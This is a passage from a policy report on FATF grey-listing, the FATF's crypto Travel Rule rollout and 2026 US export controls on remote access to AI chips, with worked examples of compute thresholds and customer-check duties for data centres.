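The European Union goes well beyond the request. It keeps its own list of high-risk countries, and banks, lawyers, accountants and other gatekeepers must apply extra checks to transactions involving them. In December 2026 the European Commission added Iraq, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, taking account of the FATF's list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (2026). It did not add Bosnia and Herzegovina, which the FATF had grey-listed on the same day as Iraq. The EU list covers only countries outside the Union, so Bulgaria did not face these extra checks during its three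 years on the grey list.

Britain, by contrast, has relaxed its rules on grey-listed countries. Its law used to require enhanced checks on customers from these countries, but since 30 June 2026 it has automatically required them only for customers from black-listed countries, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). British banks must still apply enhanced checks wherever they judge the risk to be high, and they may consider a customer's location when making that judgement. American banks also have no automatic duty to apply them for grey-listed countries, though the US Treasury advises banks to consider the lists.

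This leaves much to the judgment of banks, most of which give each country a risk score. A bank in Nairobi, for instance, has no account at the American central bank, so it keeps its dollars with a large bank in New York, its correspondent, which makes dollar payments for it. Suppose the correspondent handles 40,000 of these payments a year and earns a profit of $3 on each, or $120,000 in total. If Kenya then joins the grey list, the correspondent raises the country's risk score, and its software starts sending one payment in 20 to an employee for review. At $50 each, the 2,000 reviews cost $100,000.

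The correspondent bank is left with 20,000 dollars and the risk of a fine many times larger. It can raise its fees or close the account. Either way, a Kenyan importer who used to pay a supplier overnight may wait several days, answer questions about the invoice and pay more for the service.

The importer complains to the bank in Nairobi, and the bank complains to the finance ministry. The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that this lobbying by domestic banks is what leads listed countries to change their laws. Governments find their own bankers harder to ignore than foreign demands. Foreign lenders can add to the pressure. When Pakistan borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2019, its programme included progress on the FATF's action plan.

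### What happens to money, payments and laws

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), written for the IMF, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated how grey-listing affects capital inflows, using annual data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Other factors, such as growth, interest rates and political instability, also affect these flows, so they used machine learning to choose which of many variables to control for. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed. Foreign direct investment alone, such as building a factory or buying a company, fell by 3% of GDP.

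For a country with an economy of 100 billion dollars, that would be 7.6 billion dollars. Journalists and ministers often quote the figure.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used data from SWIFT, the network over which banks send each other payment instructions. After a country was listed, the number of payments it received from other countries fell by up to 7 to 10%, while the number it sent did not change.

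In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse used survival analysis on data from 2010 to 2015 to compare how long listed and unlisted countries took to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF required. Listed countries did so significantly faster, especially those that depended more on international finance.

The first two results look inconsistent. A loss of 7.6% of GDP would be a very large part of the foreign capital that most developing countries receive, yet the number of incoming payments fell by a tenth at most. The results differ partly because one study measured the value of capital and the other counted payments. An investor who cancels a $500 million power station reduces SWIFT's count by one payment, as does a relative abroad who decides not to send $50. Banks can also send payments through a third country,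 so direct traffic falls but the money still arrives.

The IMF estimate is probably too high, because countries often end up on the list during a coup, a debt crisis or a war, when investors would leave anyway. Control variables remove some of this effect, but they can't account for a fall in confidence that no dataset records. The payments study has less of this problem because it followed the same pairs of countries over time.

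Morse's finding has a different weakness. The FATF gives a listed country an action plan, which often includes criminalising terrorist financing, and the country also receives visits, deadlines and technical help. Her comparison cannot fully separate the effect of this attention from the fear of how banks will react. It does measure what the FATF is trying to change, and it can detect an effect even if little money has moved, because a government that expects to lose its correspondent banks may act before they leave.

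Newer work has not settled the size of the effect. Morse's 2022 book adds evidence that international banks lend less to listed countries. *Economic Consequences of Greylisting by the Financial Action Task Force* (2023), a review of the research by Louis de Koker, John Howell and Nicholas Morris, found that the consequences varied a good deal from country to country, so 7.6% of GDP is not a reliable forecast for a particular country. It seems fairly safe to say that listing speeds up legislation and makes some payments harder.

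### The United Arab Emirates, 2022 to 2024

The FATF grey-listed the United Arab Emirates in March 2022, two years after an evaluation criticised its money-laundering prosecutions and its response to other countries' requests for help. The country's economy was worth about 500 billion dollars, so the IMF estimate implied that direct investment would fall by around 15 billion a year. It rose instead, from about 21 billion dollars in 2021 to 23 billion in 2022 and 31 billion in 2023, according to the United Nations' trade and development agency.

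High oil prices helped, as did the wealthy Russians who moved to Dubai after the invasion of Ukraine. Investment might have risen even faster without the listing, but any damage was too small to see in the totals.

The government still worked hard to get off the list. It had already set up an office to coordinate the reforms, and it increased fines, inspections and money-laundering investigations. Dubai promotes itself as a safe place for international business, in competition with Singapore and increasingly Riyadh, and being listed undermines that claim even when money keeps coming in.

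The FATF removed the United Arab Emirates from its grey list in February 2024, after less than two years. Critics thought this was too soon. In 2023 a Dubai court had refused to extradite Atul and Rajesh Gupta, businessmen whom South Africa accuses of large-scale corruption, although the country's action plan covered cooperation with foreign authorities. In April 2024 the European Parliament blocked the Commission's attempt to remove the Emirates from the EU's own list, and European banks had to keep applying extra checks until 2025.

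### Pakistan, 2018 to 2022

Pakistan had more to fear, because it was short of foreign currency and needed loans. The FATF put it on the grey list in June 2018, after the United States, Britain, France and Germany nominated it. The FATF's main complaint was that armed groups under United Nations sanctions raised money openly in Pakistan. These groups included Lashkar-e-Taiba, which carried out the 2008 attacks in Mumbai.

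Pakistan's action plan had 27 items and a deadline of September 2019. By October 2019 Pakistan had largely completed five. The FATF then threatened to ask its members to warn their banks about doing business with Pakistan, and progress sped up. Pakistan had completed 14 items by February 2020, 21 by October, and 26 by June 2021, when the FATF added a second plan with seven items, based on a separate evaluation by Pakistan's regional body. Pakistan finished both plans in June 2022 and left the list in October, after an on-site visit.

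In 2020 Pakistan's parliament passed more than a dozen laws related to the plan. In February of that year, courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. In 2022, just before the decisive plenary, a court imprisoned Sajid Mir, a suspected planner of the Mumbai attacks who Pakistani officials had reportedly said was dead.

These prosecutions seem very unlikely to have happened when they did without the list. The timing also suggests that Pakistan was doing what it needed to pass. Pakistan had been on and off the list before, and nobody can yet say how much of the change will last.

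In 2021 Naafey Sardar, an economist writing for the Islamabad think tank Tabadlab, estimated that grey-listing had cost Pakistan 38 billion dollars in lost output between 2008 and 2019. Pakistan also had floods, power shortages and two balance-of-payments crises in those years, so his estimate deserves even more caution than the IMF's. Many Pakistanis considered the process political, and India's foreign minister seemed to agree when he said in July 2021 that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list.

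### Closed accounts, charities and laws for show

When a correspondent bank closes the account of a bank in Nairobi to save money on checks, that bank and its customers lose out even if none of them has done anything wrong. This practice is called de-risking. Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar of the Bank for International Settlements reported in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020) that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Low profits and sanctions explain part of the decline, but countries with weak controls on illicit finance lost more of their correspondents.

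The FATF opposes de-risking. Every plenary statement on the lists now warns against cutting off whole classes of customers and against disrupting humanitarian aid, charities and remittances, the money migrants send home. In June 2026 the FATF also gave observer status to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies. None of this changes the incentives of correspondent banks, which risk a fine for keeping a doubtful customer, while hardly any regulator punishes them for dropping an honest one.

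Governments can misuse the rules too. Under Recommendation 8, states should protect charities from abuse by terrorist financiers, and an authoritarian government can use this to justify controlling them. In December 2020 Türkiye passed a law whose official purpose was to address the FATF's criticism of Türkiye's sanctions on proliferation financing. It also let the interior ministry suspend board members of civil-society groups if they faced terrorism charges, as journalists and human-rights lawyers in Türkiye could.

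The FATF grey-listed Türkiye in October 2021 anyway, and urged it not to disrupt the legitimate work of charities. Two years later the FATF rewrote Recommendation 8 to require proportionate measures aimed only at non-profits at risk of being used to finance terrorism. This was a real correction, but it came long after many governments had passed laws restricting charities, and governments that wanted the powers in those laws have little reason to give them up.

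Countries may also pass laws for show. At least nine of the 18 jurisdictions on the present grey list have been on it and left before: Angola, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam. Their return does not prove that the first reforms were fake, because the FATF raised its standards between the listings. Its earlier listings mostly concerned missing laws, and since 2013 it has also rated results. But the relistings do suggest that the first reforms had limited effect, because countries that had passed the laws a decade ago are now back on the list for failing to use them.

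### The United States and its company owners

Smaller countries object most angrily that powerful ones escape listing. FATF membership does not itself protect a country, since Türkiye and South Africa have both been on the grey list. But no G7 member has ever been on it, even though the United States received the lowest possible rating for the transparency of company ownership in two evaluations.

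After the Task Force's 2016 evaluation of the United States, Congress passed a law requiring companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, overriding President Trump's veto in January 2021. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025, and the exemption became permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they can leave out any American owners.

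FATF assessors visited the United States in March 2026, and the FATF published their report on 1 December. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026) by Pycraft, a writer on offshore finance, they estimated that about 11,667 foreign companies a year would report their owners, while the original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies. The government "did not demonstrate" that such a narrow scope fits the risks. The companies' reports go unchecked, and state company registers generally do not collect ownership information. American investigators can trace owners in a complex case, but slowly.

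Meanwhile, the Treasury plans to delete the roughly 15 million reports it received from American companies before the exemption. It has asked the National Archives for permission, citing privacy and cybersecurity, and the public comment period ended the day before the FATF's report came out.

The rest of the report is favourable. Nine of the 11 outcomes earned a high or substantial rating, and the United States is compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations. The only other low rating was for supervision of lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) led with the two weaknesses. The Treasury, in a press release from early November, presented the evaluation as recognition of how well the system works.

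The United States therefore goes into enhanced follow-up and stays off the grey list. One of its recommended actions is to end the exemption for American owners.

The listing rules can produce this outcome without any favouritism. In the previous round, the thresholds for listing were 20 poor ratings on a country's laws and six low ratings for results. The United States has at most ten poor ratings on its laws and two low ratings for results. Kenya would also have stayed off the list with those ratings. The problem is that the tests count each outcome equally and ignore a country's size, so a poor country with many small gaps gets listed while a rich one with a single gap that criminals everywhere can use does not.

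The 2024 reform only partly answers the objection. It should spare many of the poorest countries, which is worthwhile. For rich countries, it changes only the order in which the review group takes up cases, and a country enters the queue only if it has already failed the tests. The United States qualifies for priority as an FATF member, as a high-income country and as the owner of a financial sector far above 10 billion dollars, but it still never enters the queue. RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) quotes Tom Keatinge, who studies illicit finance at RUSI, as saying that the FATF should also apply "higher standards" to the international financial centres that let illicit money through. That would answer the objection better. For example, the FATF could refer any large financial centre with a low rating on company ownership for review,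 whatever its other ratings.

Even listing the United States might not achieve much. A correspondent bank in New York can drop a bank in Nairobi because it has thousands of other customers, but banks in Nairobi and Frankfurt need dollars and so cannot drop their New York correspondents. Listing would embarrass the United States somewhat, but it would not delay its importers' payments.

The same difficulty would be more serious for compute, because the United States would be the most likely sponsor of worldwide customer checks and American companies design most of the chips. If the United States asked Malaysia to find the real owners behind its compute customers, Malaysia could point out that its own rating for company ownership is moderate, while the American rating is low.

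## How the FATF brought cryptocurrency firms under its rules

FATF listing pushes states to follow existing rules, but governments have not yet agreed on any for compute providers. The closest precedent for writing such rules is the FATF's work on cryptocurrency. The FATF identified cryptocurrency's risks in 2014, and 12 years later many countries still do not apply the rules that followed.

### From a warning to a targeted review

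The FATF's rules cover businesses that exchange, transfer or store virtual assets for customers. Virtual assets are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, that people can trade or transfer and use for payment or investment. FATF documents call these businesses virtual asset service providers, or "crypto firms" for short in this report. Crypto firms do for tokens roughly what banks do for money, so the FATF could make them gatekeepers without inventing many new duties.

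In October 2018, four years after identifying the risks, the FATF amended Recommendation 15, which deals with new technologies, to require states to license or register crypto firms and supervise them. An interpretive note in June 2019 set out the details, covering customer checks, record keeping, suspicious-transaction reports, penalties and help to other states.

The FATF has reviewed progress every year since 2020. In February 2023 it adopted a roadmap to speed it up, and in March 2024 it published a table showing which steps each country with an important crypto sector had taken. The table covers all FATF members, plus any other jurisdiction with more than 0.25% of world crypto trading or one of the 30 largest groups of users. When the FATF (2026) released the latest version, it said these jurisdictions together account for about 97% of the market.

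The table is a milder measure than the grey list. Countries supply the answers themselves, and the FATF stresses that inclusion implies nothing about a country's risk or compliance. But the table is public, and it shows that Vietnam answered "no" to all five questions about regulating the industry.

On 30 October 2026 the FATF announced a targeted review of jurisdictions with important crypto sectors. It will publish the first findings in June 2027 and more in October 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). The FATF says it will choose the jurisdictions by objective criteria and follow up faster than usual, but it has published neither the criteria nor the names. It can also use the grey list, as it has with the British Virgin Islands, whose action plan includes better supervision of crypto firms.

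### What travels with a transfer

The most demanding new duty is the Travel Rule, which adapts Recommendation 16, the FATF's standard for bank transfers. It requires information about the sender and recipient to accompany a payment. For example, if a customer of an exchange in Singapore sends 5,000 dollars' worth of tokens to a friend who uses an exchange in Malaysia, information about both people must accompany the transfer.

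1. The Singapore exchange has already verified its customer's identity. It asks for the friend's name and wallet address, the string of characters that works like an account number.
2. It finds out which firm holds that wallet and checks that the firm is fit to deal with and can protect personal data. This is harder than for a bank, because a wallet address does not name the firm behind it.
3. It sends the Malaysian exchange the names and wallet addresses of both people. It adds one further detail about the sender: a physical address, a national identity number, a customer number, or a date and place of birth.
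4. The Malaysian exchange compares the friend's name with its own records and looks for anything missing.
5. Both exchanges keep the information and give it to the authorities on request.

The tokens move over a blockchain, a shared public ledger, while the firms send the personal details through a separate private channel. The FATF's *Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach for Virtual Assets and VASPs* rules out sending these details after the transfer. States may relax the requirements for transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros, where the firms must still exchange names and wallet addresses but normally need not verify them.

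Now suppose the friend uses an exchange in Vietnam, which has no Travel Rule law. The Vietnamese exchange has no duty to receive, check or keep the details, and may not have the software to do so. The Singapore exchange can send the details anyway, without knowing who will read them, or it can refuse the transfer and perhaps lose the customer to a less careful competitor.

Transfers in the other direction are harder to handle. The tokens arrive without any details, and the Singapore exchange cannot block them because a blockchain transfer does not need the recipient's permission. The exchange can only hold off crediting its customer until somebody explains where the tokens came from. People in the industry call this the "sunrise issue" because the rule, like the sunrise, comes at different times in different countries.

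Some transfers have no firm at the other end because the other party uses an "unhosted" wallet, which is software that the owner controls directly. Under the FATF's *Updated Guidance* (2021), the full Travel Rule does not apply to these transfers, so an exchange has to rely mainly on what its own customer tells it.

In June 2025 the FATF also revised the underlying standard, R.16, to standardise the details on cross-border person-to-person payments above 1,000 dollars or euros. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates Travel Rule* explains that the changes will take effect by the end of 2030. The details will include the sender's date of birth and, according to 21 Analytics' *FATF Recommendation 16 Updated* (2025), the recipient's country and town. The revision applies to crypto firms only indirectly, through the framework for new technologies, and binds them only once their own countries legislate.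 Some countries may therefore rewrite their Travel Rule laws before they have enforced the original version.

### What the 2026 survey counted

In July 2026 the FATF announced that 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had passed Travel Rule laws, up from 73% a year earlier. That percentage leaves out many jurisdictions. It is 91 out of 109, although 147 jurisdictions answered the survey and the FATF's network has 205 (FATF, 2026).

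| Group | Jurisdictions in the group | Share with a Travel Rule law (91) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted in the 83% | 109 | 83% |
| Answered the Travel Rule questions, according to a footnote | 129 | 71% |
| Answered any part of the survey | 147 | 62% |
| Whole FATF network | 205 | 44% |

The FATF does not explain the difference between 109 and 129. It probably left out the 21 jurisdictions that ban crypto firms completely, which is reasonable because they have no lawful firms for the rule to cover. The 58 jurisdictions that did not reply are harder to excuse, and the FATF itself assumes they have made no progress.

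The rise from 73% to 83% also overstates the progress, because the number of countries counted fell from 117 to 109. The number with a law grew only from 85 to 91, which would be 78% of the old total. Similarly, the share of respondents that had assessed the risks of crypto rose from 76% to 86%, but the number that had done so was 124 in both years. These comparisons are rough, because different countries may have answered each time, but they suggest that the spread of new laws has slowed.

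The number of jurisdictions that had taken supervisory or enforcement action over the Travel Rule barely rose, from 35 by 2025 to 36 by 2026. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law in 2026, 55 (60%) had never taken any such action, which includes issuing a finding or directive to a crypto firm. The FATF put this share at "almost half" in its summary, but that does not match its own count. The 60% is the better figure because the FATF gave the counts behind it and it is close to the previous year's. In 2025 the share was 59%, or 50 out of 85, according to CoinSwitch's *What does FATF’s update on R15 implementation mean*.

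Countries reported all of this about themselves, and nobody verified it. Mutual evaluations and their follow-up reports provide a check, since they also rate technical compliance with R.15.

| Year | Rated | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant | Share in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 54 | 1 | 12 | 33 | 8 | 24% |
| 2023 | 98 | 1 | 24 | 50 | 23 | 26% |
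| 2024 | 130 | 1 | 32 | 65 | 32 | 25% |
| 2025 | 138 | 1 | 40 | 68 | 29 | 30% |
| 2026 | 149 | 1 | 51 | 64 | 33 | 35% |

The share of countries with good ratings hardly changed until 2024, partly because many countries were getting their first rating. It has since risen by about five percentage points a year. At that pace, it would pass 50% in 2029 or 2030.

Governments report more compliance than assessors find. In the survey, 95 of 130 respondents (73%) said they required crypto firms to hold a licence or register, but assessors found that only 59 of the 149 countries they had rated (40%) did so satisfactorily. Only 43 of the 149 met or mostly met the criterion on customer checks and the Travel Rule. Some of these ratings are years old, which explains part of the difference. But Belgium was rated non-compliant in 2025, even though it reported having a licensing law, a Travel Rule law and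 inspections.

The Bahamas is the only country with full marks on R.15, which it earned in 2022. That November, the crypto exchange FTX, which had its headquarters there, collapsed after its founder had misused billions of dollars of customers' money. The rating was not necessarily wrong, because R.15 covers money laundering rather than an exchange's honesty or solvency, but customers could not rely on it as a sign of good supervision.

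### Offshore firms, missing operators and empty bans

A crypto firm can register in one country and serve customers in dozens of others. R.15 only requires a state to license firms created or located on its territory. About a third of the jurisdictions with licensing rules also require a licence from some foreign firms, such as those that advertise to residents or use local payment systems.

Such rules are hard to enforce against a firm with no local office. Some offshore firms advise customers to disguise their location or give false details. Others open an account at a licensed exchange, pose as an ordinary retail customer and pass their own customers' trades through it, so the exchange serves people it has never checked. Governments have responded with public warnings, removal of apps from app stores, restrictions on access to local banks, and prosecutions. In February 2026 the FATF approved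 a separate report on how criminals exploit the differences between countries' rules.

The worst case the FATF describes is a financial group in Cambodia that laundered at least 4 billion dollars between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least 37 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. When the issuer of a stablecoin (a token tied in value to an ordinary currency) froze 29 million dollars in a wallet linked to the group, the group launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. Cambodia told the FATF that it had a licensing law and had taken enforcement action against crypto firms, but it had no Travel Rule law.

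In decentralised finance (DeFi), a program on a blockchain carries out trades or loans between users, so there may be no company to license. The FATF exempts a DeFi service only if nobody controls it in practice. Its standards still apply if the person in control is hard to find. The FATF has found that many services presented as decentralised still have someone in charge.

Most governments have not found these people. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered the survey, 132 (93%) had not identified any DeFi service on their territory that fell under the rules. Four required such services to be licensed or registered, two had licensed or registered one, and one had taken enforcement action. The news agency ANI reported in *FATF Warns on Rising DeFi Misuse by Criminals, Urges Global Action* (2026) that this 93% "have not implemented" the standards. That is harsher than the survey supports, because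 some of these jurisdictions may have no such service.

The FATF also allows states to ban crypto firms instead of regulating them. The share of respondents with a full or partial ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. A ban appeals to governments with few trained supervisors because it takes one law and no licensing office. But customers can still reach foreign exchanges on their phones, and illegal traders don't report suspicious transactions. Enforcing a ban requires investigators who understand the industry, and a government that chose a ban was probably hoping to avoid hiring them.

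The FATF's report is inconsistent on whether these states are improving. According to its summary, they have made no progress in punishing illegal firms, but in its detailed results, 16 of the 21 countries with a full ban had taken some action, compared with 9 of 17 a year earlier. The counts are more persuasive, though they too are self-reported, and a single warning letter might qualify as action. Assessors have rated 22 of the 33 countries with full or partial bans and found only six largely compliant, including China, which was rated in 2020.

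### How long compute rules might take

Four years after the 2019 note, 35 countries reported having a Travel Rule law. The number rose to 85 after six years and 91 after seven, and 36 of those 91 had enforced the law. If governments agreed on detailed rules for compute in mid-2027 and the rules spread at the same pace, 35 countries would have a compute law in 2031, and about the same number would be enforcing one in 2034. The first targeted review would report in 2035.

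This is very slow for AI. Even if the computing used for leading models only doubled every year, the slow end of the range Egan and Heim expected, it would grow 128-fold in those seven years. A threshold set in 2027 would be badly out of date by the time most supervisors started work. The FATF could also adapt an existing rule, R.16, and already had regional bodies, trained assessors and financial intelligence units. A new compute body would have to build equivalents of all of these.

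Compute rules would be useful if they covered the countries with large numbers of advanced chips, even if far fewer than 91 countries adopted them. The FATF's own members also moved faster than the rest. By 2026, 34 of its 38 members had a Travel Rule law. Of the other four, China and Saudi Arabia ban crypto firms, Russia was still working on a law, and Argentina reported that it didn't have one. Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore all reported having the law, inspecting crypto firms and taking action against some of them. A compute body could publish a table like the FATF's early, perhaps listing every state with more than 0.25% of the world's advanced chips, instead of waiting more than four years after writing the rules, as the FATF did.

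Data centres are also easier to find than crypto firms because somebody has to supply them with large amounts of electricity. The 32,500 H100 chips needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days draw about 23 megawatts before cooling. Data centres are also harder to move. A crypto firm that dislikes a new law can register elsewhere within weeks, while a data-centre owner can move its next project but not easily its existing building. The offshore problem therefore shrinks if licensing depends on where the chips are rather than where the provider is registered. However, the data centre's customers can still leave, so the host country still has a reason to keep its rules lax.

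Seeing a data centre does not show who is using its chips. A compute reseller closely resembles an offshore crypto firm that poses as a retail customer. A Travel Rule for compute could require the reseller to send the data centre the verified name and beneficial owner of the final user, along with the number of chips and hours. The sunrise issue would return if the reseller's country had no such law. But the data centre would be in a stronger position than a crypto exchange, because it can withhold access until the details arrive and cut off access if they turn out to be false. A strict host country could therefore impose its standards on resellers from lax countries.

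The nearest counterpart to an unhosted wallet is a company that owns its chips and so has no provider to check it. The FATF has already warned of a small-scale version of this, in which criminals can run freely available AI models on their own graphics processors to avoid the safeguards of commercial services. Training spread over many owners' machines, as with INTELLECT-1, resembles DeFi, although each machine still has an owner and somebody has to organise the run. In both cases, the chip seller might be the last business able to check the buyer.

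A ban can fail even when the machines are visible. Bitcoin miners, like AI developers, fill buildings with power-hungry chips, and China banned mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell to zero that July and was back above a fifth by September. The estimate relies on miners' internet addresses, which they can disguise, so some had probably kept mining there in secret. Miners can scatter their machines among many small sites because the machines hardly need to communicate. A large AI training run is harder to scatter, but the methods are improving, and an inspector who looked only for enormous buildings would miss a scattered run.

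## United States export controls on rented compute

The FATF's rules for crypto firms spread slowly. The United States has not waited for an international agreement on compute, and twice in 2026 it used its export laws to make companies abroad check who uses American chips.

### Customer checks as a condition of sale

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January and concerned sales to China itself. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had until then refused licences by default for any advanced chip bound for China. It now reviews applications for the Nvidia H200 and less powerful chips case by case, if the exporter meets a long list of conditions.

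The rule grades chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip must score below 21,000 to qualify. An H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000.

Several conditions concern the buyer's own customers. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and submit it to BIS. Those procedures must exclude military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and companies on American restricted lists, even as remote users. The exporter must also list every intended remote user from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of any model trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS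 agrees. Banks have no equivalent duty to track what a customer makes with a loan.

None of this depends on Chinese law, because the exporter needs a licence and must get the information from the buyer to obtain it. A buyer who refuses gets no chips. The law firm Morgan Lewis likewise advises data-centre builders that exporters must require recipients to vet their own customers and users (*Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects*, 2026).

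Verification is the weak point. A Chinese company must tell an American agency which Chinese customers it serves, and it has a strong incentive to omit any that could cause it trouble. BIS promises to check exporters' statements routinely, by any method it thinks appropriate, but its inspectors cannot enter a data centre in China without Chinese consent.

The rules also protect American supply by capping exports of a chip to China at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment.

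In the rule, BIS also kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Shanghai firm therefore had a better chance of being allowed to buy H200s for Shanghai than for a subsidiary in Malaysia, even though it could rent them in Malaysia.

### The November rule

BIS itself opened the rental route by concluding in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, a Chinese-owned company has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, as BIS repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). But that requirement applied to the company receiving the chips, so Aolani, the Southeast Asian firm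 in the ByteDance case, could receive them and rent them out.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly, including by requiring a licence to log in to a controlled chip. The bill had not become law by July, and the statute still covered only the movement of items. BIS then worked within the existing law by keeping the control on the chip and making the licence depend on who would use the chip remotely.

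The result is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule covers data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes them as being in those countries.

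Suppose an American chip maker wants to sell 5,000 B200s to Selat Cloud, a hypothetical Malaysian provider. The chip maker has to find out whom Selat will serve. If Selat plans to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Shanghai company, those chips total 36 million TPP, three times the rule's threshold of 12 million, and the sale needs a licence, which BIS will grant or deny case by case.

Now suppose Selat has no Chinese customers at first but takes one on two years later. Selat itself must then get a licence before it gives the customer that much capacity. Morrison Foerster points out that this duty falls on whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. The duty also applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

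Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". The United States cannot take back chips already in Malaysia, but it can withhold the next generation, and a provider with old chips soon loses its best customers.

The rule therefore requires data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, much as R.10 requires banks to. They must find out whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. For Ridgeway, the fictional company with a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, Selat would have to trace ownership much as the bank in Kuala Lumpur did. But the bank needed the name of a natural person, while the licence depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If Ridgeway's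 main shareholder turned out to be an individual living in Shanghai, Selat would have a strong reason to ask more questions but not necessarily a duty to get a licence.

Selat also has to judge what some customers are doing. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos for users of shops and social media. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* explains that anything that generates text, images, video or code does not qualify. ByteDance does both kinds of work, and the same chips can do either. A provider that doesn't look at its customers' code would have to rely on a contract and on patterns of use, and a customer could try to imitate the patterns of a recommender system.

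### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold is small by the standards of AI. TechPowerUp puts an H100 at about 15,800 TPP and explains that a facility's aggregate TPP is the total for all its accelerators. An H100 running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, as assumed earlier, performs about 3.08 × 10^21 operations.

- Chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
- Operations in 90 days: 760 × 3.08 × 10^21 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24

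A B200 scores 36,000 TPP and performs about 7.0 × 10^21 operations in the same period.

- Chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s
- Operations in 90 days: 333 × 7.0 × 10^21 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24

The totals match because TPP already accounts for speed. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, however many chips are used. This is an advantage over a threshold set as a number of chips, which would allow more computing power with every new chip model. If the customer trains with 8-bit numbers, the same 12 million TPP gives about 4.7 × 10^24 operations.

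Even that is far below the 10^26 operations at which American developers once had to report a training run. A customer who stayed exactly at the threshold and used 16-bit numbers would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would come to about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the threshold, so the rule covers a project of that size unless the recommender exemption applies.

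The low figure covers many more customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. At two dollars per chip-hour, 760 H100s for 90 days would cost about 3.3 million dollars, which a medium-sized company could afford. The chips would also draw only about half a megawatt before cooling, so an inspector looking for very large users of electricity would overlook them.

The threshold measures capacity, whereas Egan and Heim's counts operations. An exporter can check capacity before a sale, without predicting how long the customer will use the chips. But a customer just below the threshold can keep training indefinitely, and one that rents 1,000 H100s for an afternoon exceeds it.

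The rule partly deals with customers who split their orders. It adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule would therefore apply if Selat split one Chinese customer's order between two of its own connected sites. It is less clear what happens when a customer rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers and connects them itself, with each provider seeing only its own 700 chips.

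Lawyers also differ slightly in how they describe what the threshold counts. Wiley Rein describes it as computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural and advises operators to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers apart from the rest, which suggests a combined count. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from Selat, a licence is required only under the second reading. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity by the deadline of 19 January 2027.

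### Five countries on an American list

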